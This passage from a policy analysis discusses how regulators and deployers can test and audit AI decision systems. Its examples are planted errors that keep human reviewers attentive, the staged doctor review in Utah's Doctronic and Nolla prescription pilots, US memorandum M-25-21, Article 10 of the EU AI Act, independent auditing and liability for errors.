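Sampling works only if the people who check the sample are paying attention. An auditor can test this by planting cases whose answers she already knows. Yin and colleagues propose that the software show a deliberately wrong result in a small, random share of cases, and that reviewers earn a bonus for each one they correct.

An office can plant errors for reviewers to find, so that it can pay them for attention even when real errors are rare. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer needs to expect an extra $1 to read a case carefully and then catches half of the errors. If the office plants errors in 5 per cent of cases, careful reading gives the reviewer a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent chance of a bonus on each case, so a $40 bonus is enough. The bonuses cost an average of $1 a case, however accurate the AI becomes.

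Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make planted cases. The office can alter a correct result, which is easy to do in large numbers but may look artificial. It can also reuse real mistakes that someone has corrected, but a new system has few of these, especially for groups that the tests left out.

Planted cases also measure the catch rate, *d*. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. If the same reviewers find errors in 2 per cent of real cases, the software's actual error rate is probably about 3.3 per cent.

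An auditor can also submit invented applications to the software itself. She could write 100 applications from farm workers with seasonal pay, even if the office receives only five real ones a month. This test covers only the problems she has thought of. The office must also make sure no planted refusal reaches a real claimant.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah uses a version of staged review. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for companies that test AI under an agreed plan. In January 2026, Doctronic launched a chatbot there that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The chatbot checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances.

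The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, requires doctors to check every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

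If doctors found no serious error in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. If they found none in all 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24 per cent. The first stage also averages little more than one patient per drug. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads the state's medical licensing board, as saying that blood thinners on the list can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The first 250 patients may include few who take blood thinners.

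Sampling by drug class would help. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, but the signed agreement requires review of only 250 patients overall.

The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the chatbot, but it sets no pass mark for moving to the next stage and no error rate that would restore full review. Officials promised in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic would have to demonstrate safety at each stage, and pointed out that the state could change or cancel the pilot, but the standard for either decision is left to their judgement.

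The pilot also skipped the first two stages of the sequence. Doctronic's main published evidence was a study of 500 telehealth visits in which its diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases, but diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether a drug is still safe. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

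Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from a small sample over the first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because it covered only renewals that the first doctor had questioned.

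The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about signs of bleeding, both doctors might have missed the problem. In the Nigerian study, doctors who met the patients saw less improvement than doctors who only read the notes. A better test in Utah would therefore require doctors to interview some of the patients themselves.

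The chatbot passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31 per cent of these referrals, or about nine of every 100 requests, too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning might help patients, but the results so far come from the more cautious version, so the company would need to test the new one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying it isn't rushing to make the chatbot less cautious.

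About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. After seven months a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the published results can't show what happens without that approval. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) and the American College of Physicians object to removing the doctor's approval.

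A second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues the prescriptions and a doctor checks them daily. Doctors then check a weekly sample. Even 600 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent. That is a looser limit than Doctronic's, but a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug. The overall error rate could still hide a higher rate in one group of patients. The app uses photographs of faces, and if only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, their results will provide little evidence of how well it reads photographs of dark skin.

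### M-25-21 and Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. An agency that can't see a supplier's model or data must test the model another way, for example by sending it cases and examining the answers. Agencies must also monitor the system afterwards. Someone who wasn't directly involved in developing the system must review the agency's assessment of its impact.

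The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply. It doesn't set a sample size for the tests, require a separate result for each language, or link the level of human review to the results. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. An agency short of staff might use this waiver, although it would have to report it and publish a summary. The memorandum doesn't bind state agencies that run their own systems, such as Michigan's SNAP office.

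Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes providers responsible for the data used to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends it to be used. A provider that sells benefits software for rural Romania could not rely only on data from Berlin. The article won't apply to benefits or credit decisions until December 2027.

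But the provider defines the intended purpose, and a broad description such as "benefit applications in the EU" may not show that the tests included few farm workers. Article 10 also doesn't require the deployer to run a local test or a shadow trial. M-25-21 comes closer to requiring one, because its duty falls on the agency that will use the system. No known study has measured whether either rule has prevented wrongful denials.

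### Places with few users

Testing costs the most per person where a system has the fewest users. An $18,000 test costs about 2 cents per person for a language with a million applicants and $9 per person for one with 2,000. If the smaller group submits 200 applications a year, collecting 3,000 cases will take 15 years. But reviewing all 200 costs $1,200 a year, so the office can keep full review for that group.

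That doesn't help if no available reviewer speaks the language. Several organisations could then share a test set. If ten agencies split the cost of an $18,000 set, each pays $1,800, and they can use it again when the software changes. They should keep part of it secret so that developers can't train their systems on the answers. Each agency would still need a small local test, because a shared set of clear photographs wouldn't have revealed the problems caused by bad lighting in Thai clinics.

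A deployer that stands to save money should pay for its own test. An office that saves $60,000 by no longer reviewing 10,000 cases a year would recover the cost of an $18,000 test in less than four months. Shared test sets are a good use of donors' or governments' money because most of the benefit goes to others besides the deployer. At the World Food Programme's cost of less than $40 an interview, 3,000 new interviews would cost a donor less than $120,000.

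### Delay

Testing can also leave people without a service while it runs. Doctronic wrote in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told ASCO AI in Oncology that AI will matter most when it provides care that people would otherwise go without.

But full review does not have to delay the service. Patients in Utah could already renew prescriptions through the chatbot while doctors checked every case. A clinic without a doctor could have remote doctors check its first few hundred cases.

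The standard should also depend on the care patients would get without the AI. In the earlier village example, a health worker chose the right treatment for 60 per cent of patients and AI alone would choose it for 70 per cent. Using the AI there would be justified without proof that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A trial with about 350 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the ministry can't supply every village at once, it could choose the first ones by lottery and compare them with those still waiting, so that the trial delays nobody. The ministry would still have to watch for rare but serious harm, which a trial of 700 patients could easily miss.

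### Deployers that grade themselves

A deployer that wants to save money has a reason to find few errors. Even an honest deployer can be too lenient, as the Kenyan clinics may have been when their own staff found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. An outside auditor should choose the sample and recheck some cases where the reviewer agreed with the software.

Utah has moved toward such requirements. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, lists an independent evaluation and outside validation of Doctronic's data among the changes to the pilot. Nolla's contract allows the company to share data with auditors the state has vetted. The state also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals, so finding enough qualified auditors could become difficult.

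Auditors need to be independent of the companies they check, because a company that can choose and pay its own auditor may look for a lenient one. A regulator could instead charge every deployer a fee and assign the auditors itself. This would also create the funded demand that Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider necessary for audit capacity to grow.

Audits need to continue after the first approval. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, recognises the staged review as a meaningful safeguard. But TechTarget reports that she also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs.

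### Making deployers pay for errors

Liability would give deployers their own reason to test, because it raises *s*, the share of the damage they bear. If the benefits office bore more than 30 per cent of the damage instead of 10, both its $6 reviews of ordinary cases and its $30 specialist reviews of farm workers' cases would be worth their cost.

It isn't yet clear how much of the damage Doctronic would bear. According to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello says the courts haven't settled who is responsible when such an AI makes a mistake. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is stricter because it bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for harm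 from the AI's output.

Lawsuits alone aren't enough, since many people never learn that a refusal was wrong. A regulator could use random audits to charge for errors that nobody reports. If auditors check one decision in 20 and find a wrongful denial that did $2,000 of damage, it probably represents about 20 such errors, so the regulator could charge the office $40,000. On average, the office would then pay for all the damage it does. The charge should cover wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials. If it covered only denials, the office would have an incentive to check only its refusals, the opposite of a SNAP agency's incentive.

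A small charity could not afford a $40,000 charge, and the risk of one might stop it from offering a useful service. Its funder could pay for the audit and, if the result is bad, require full review without imposing a fine.
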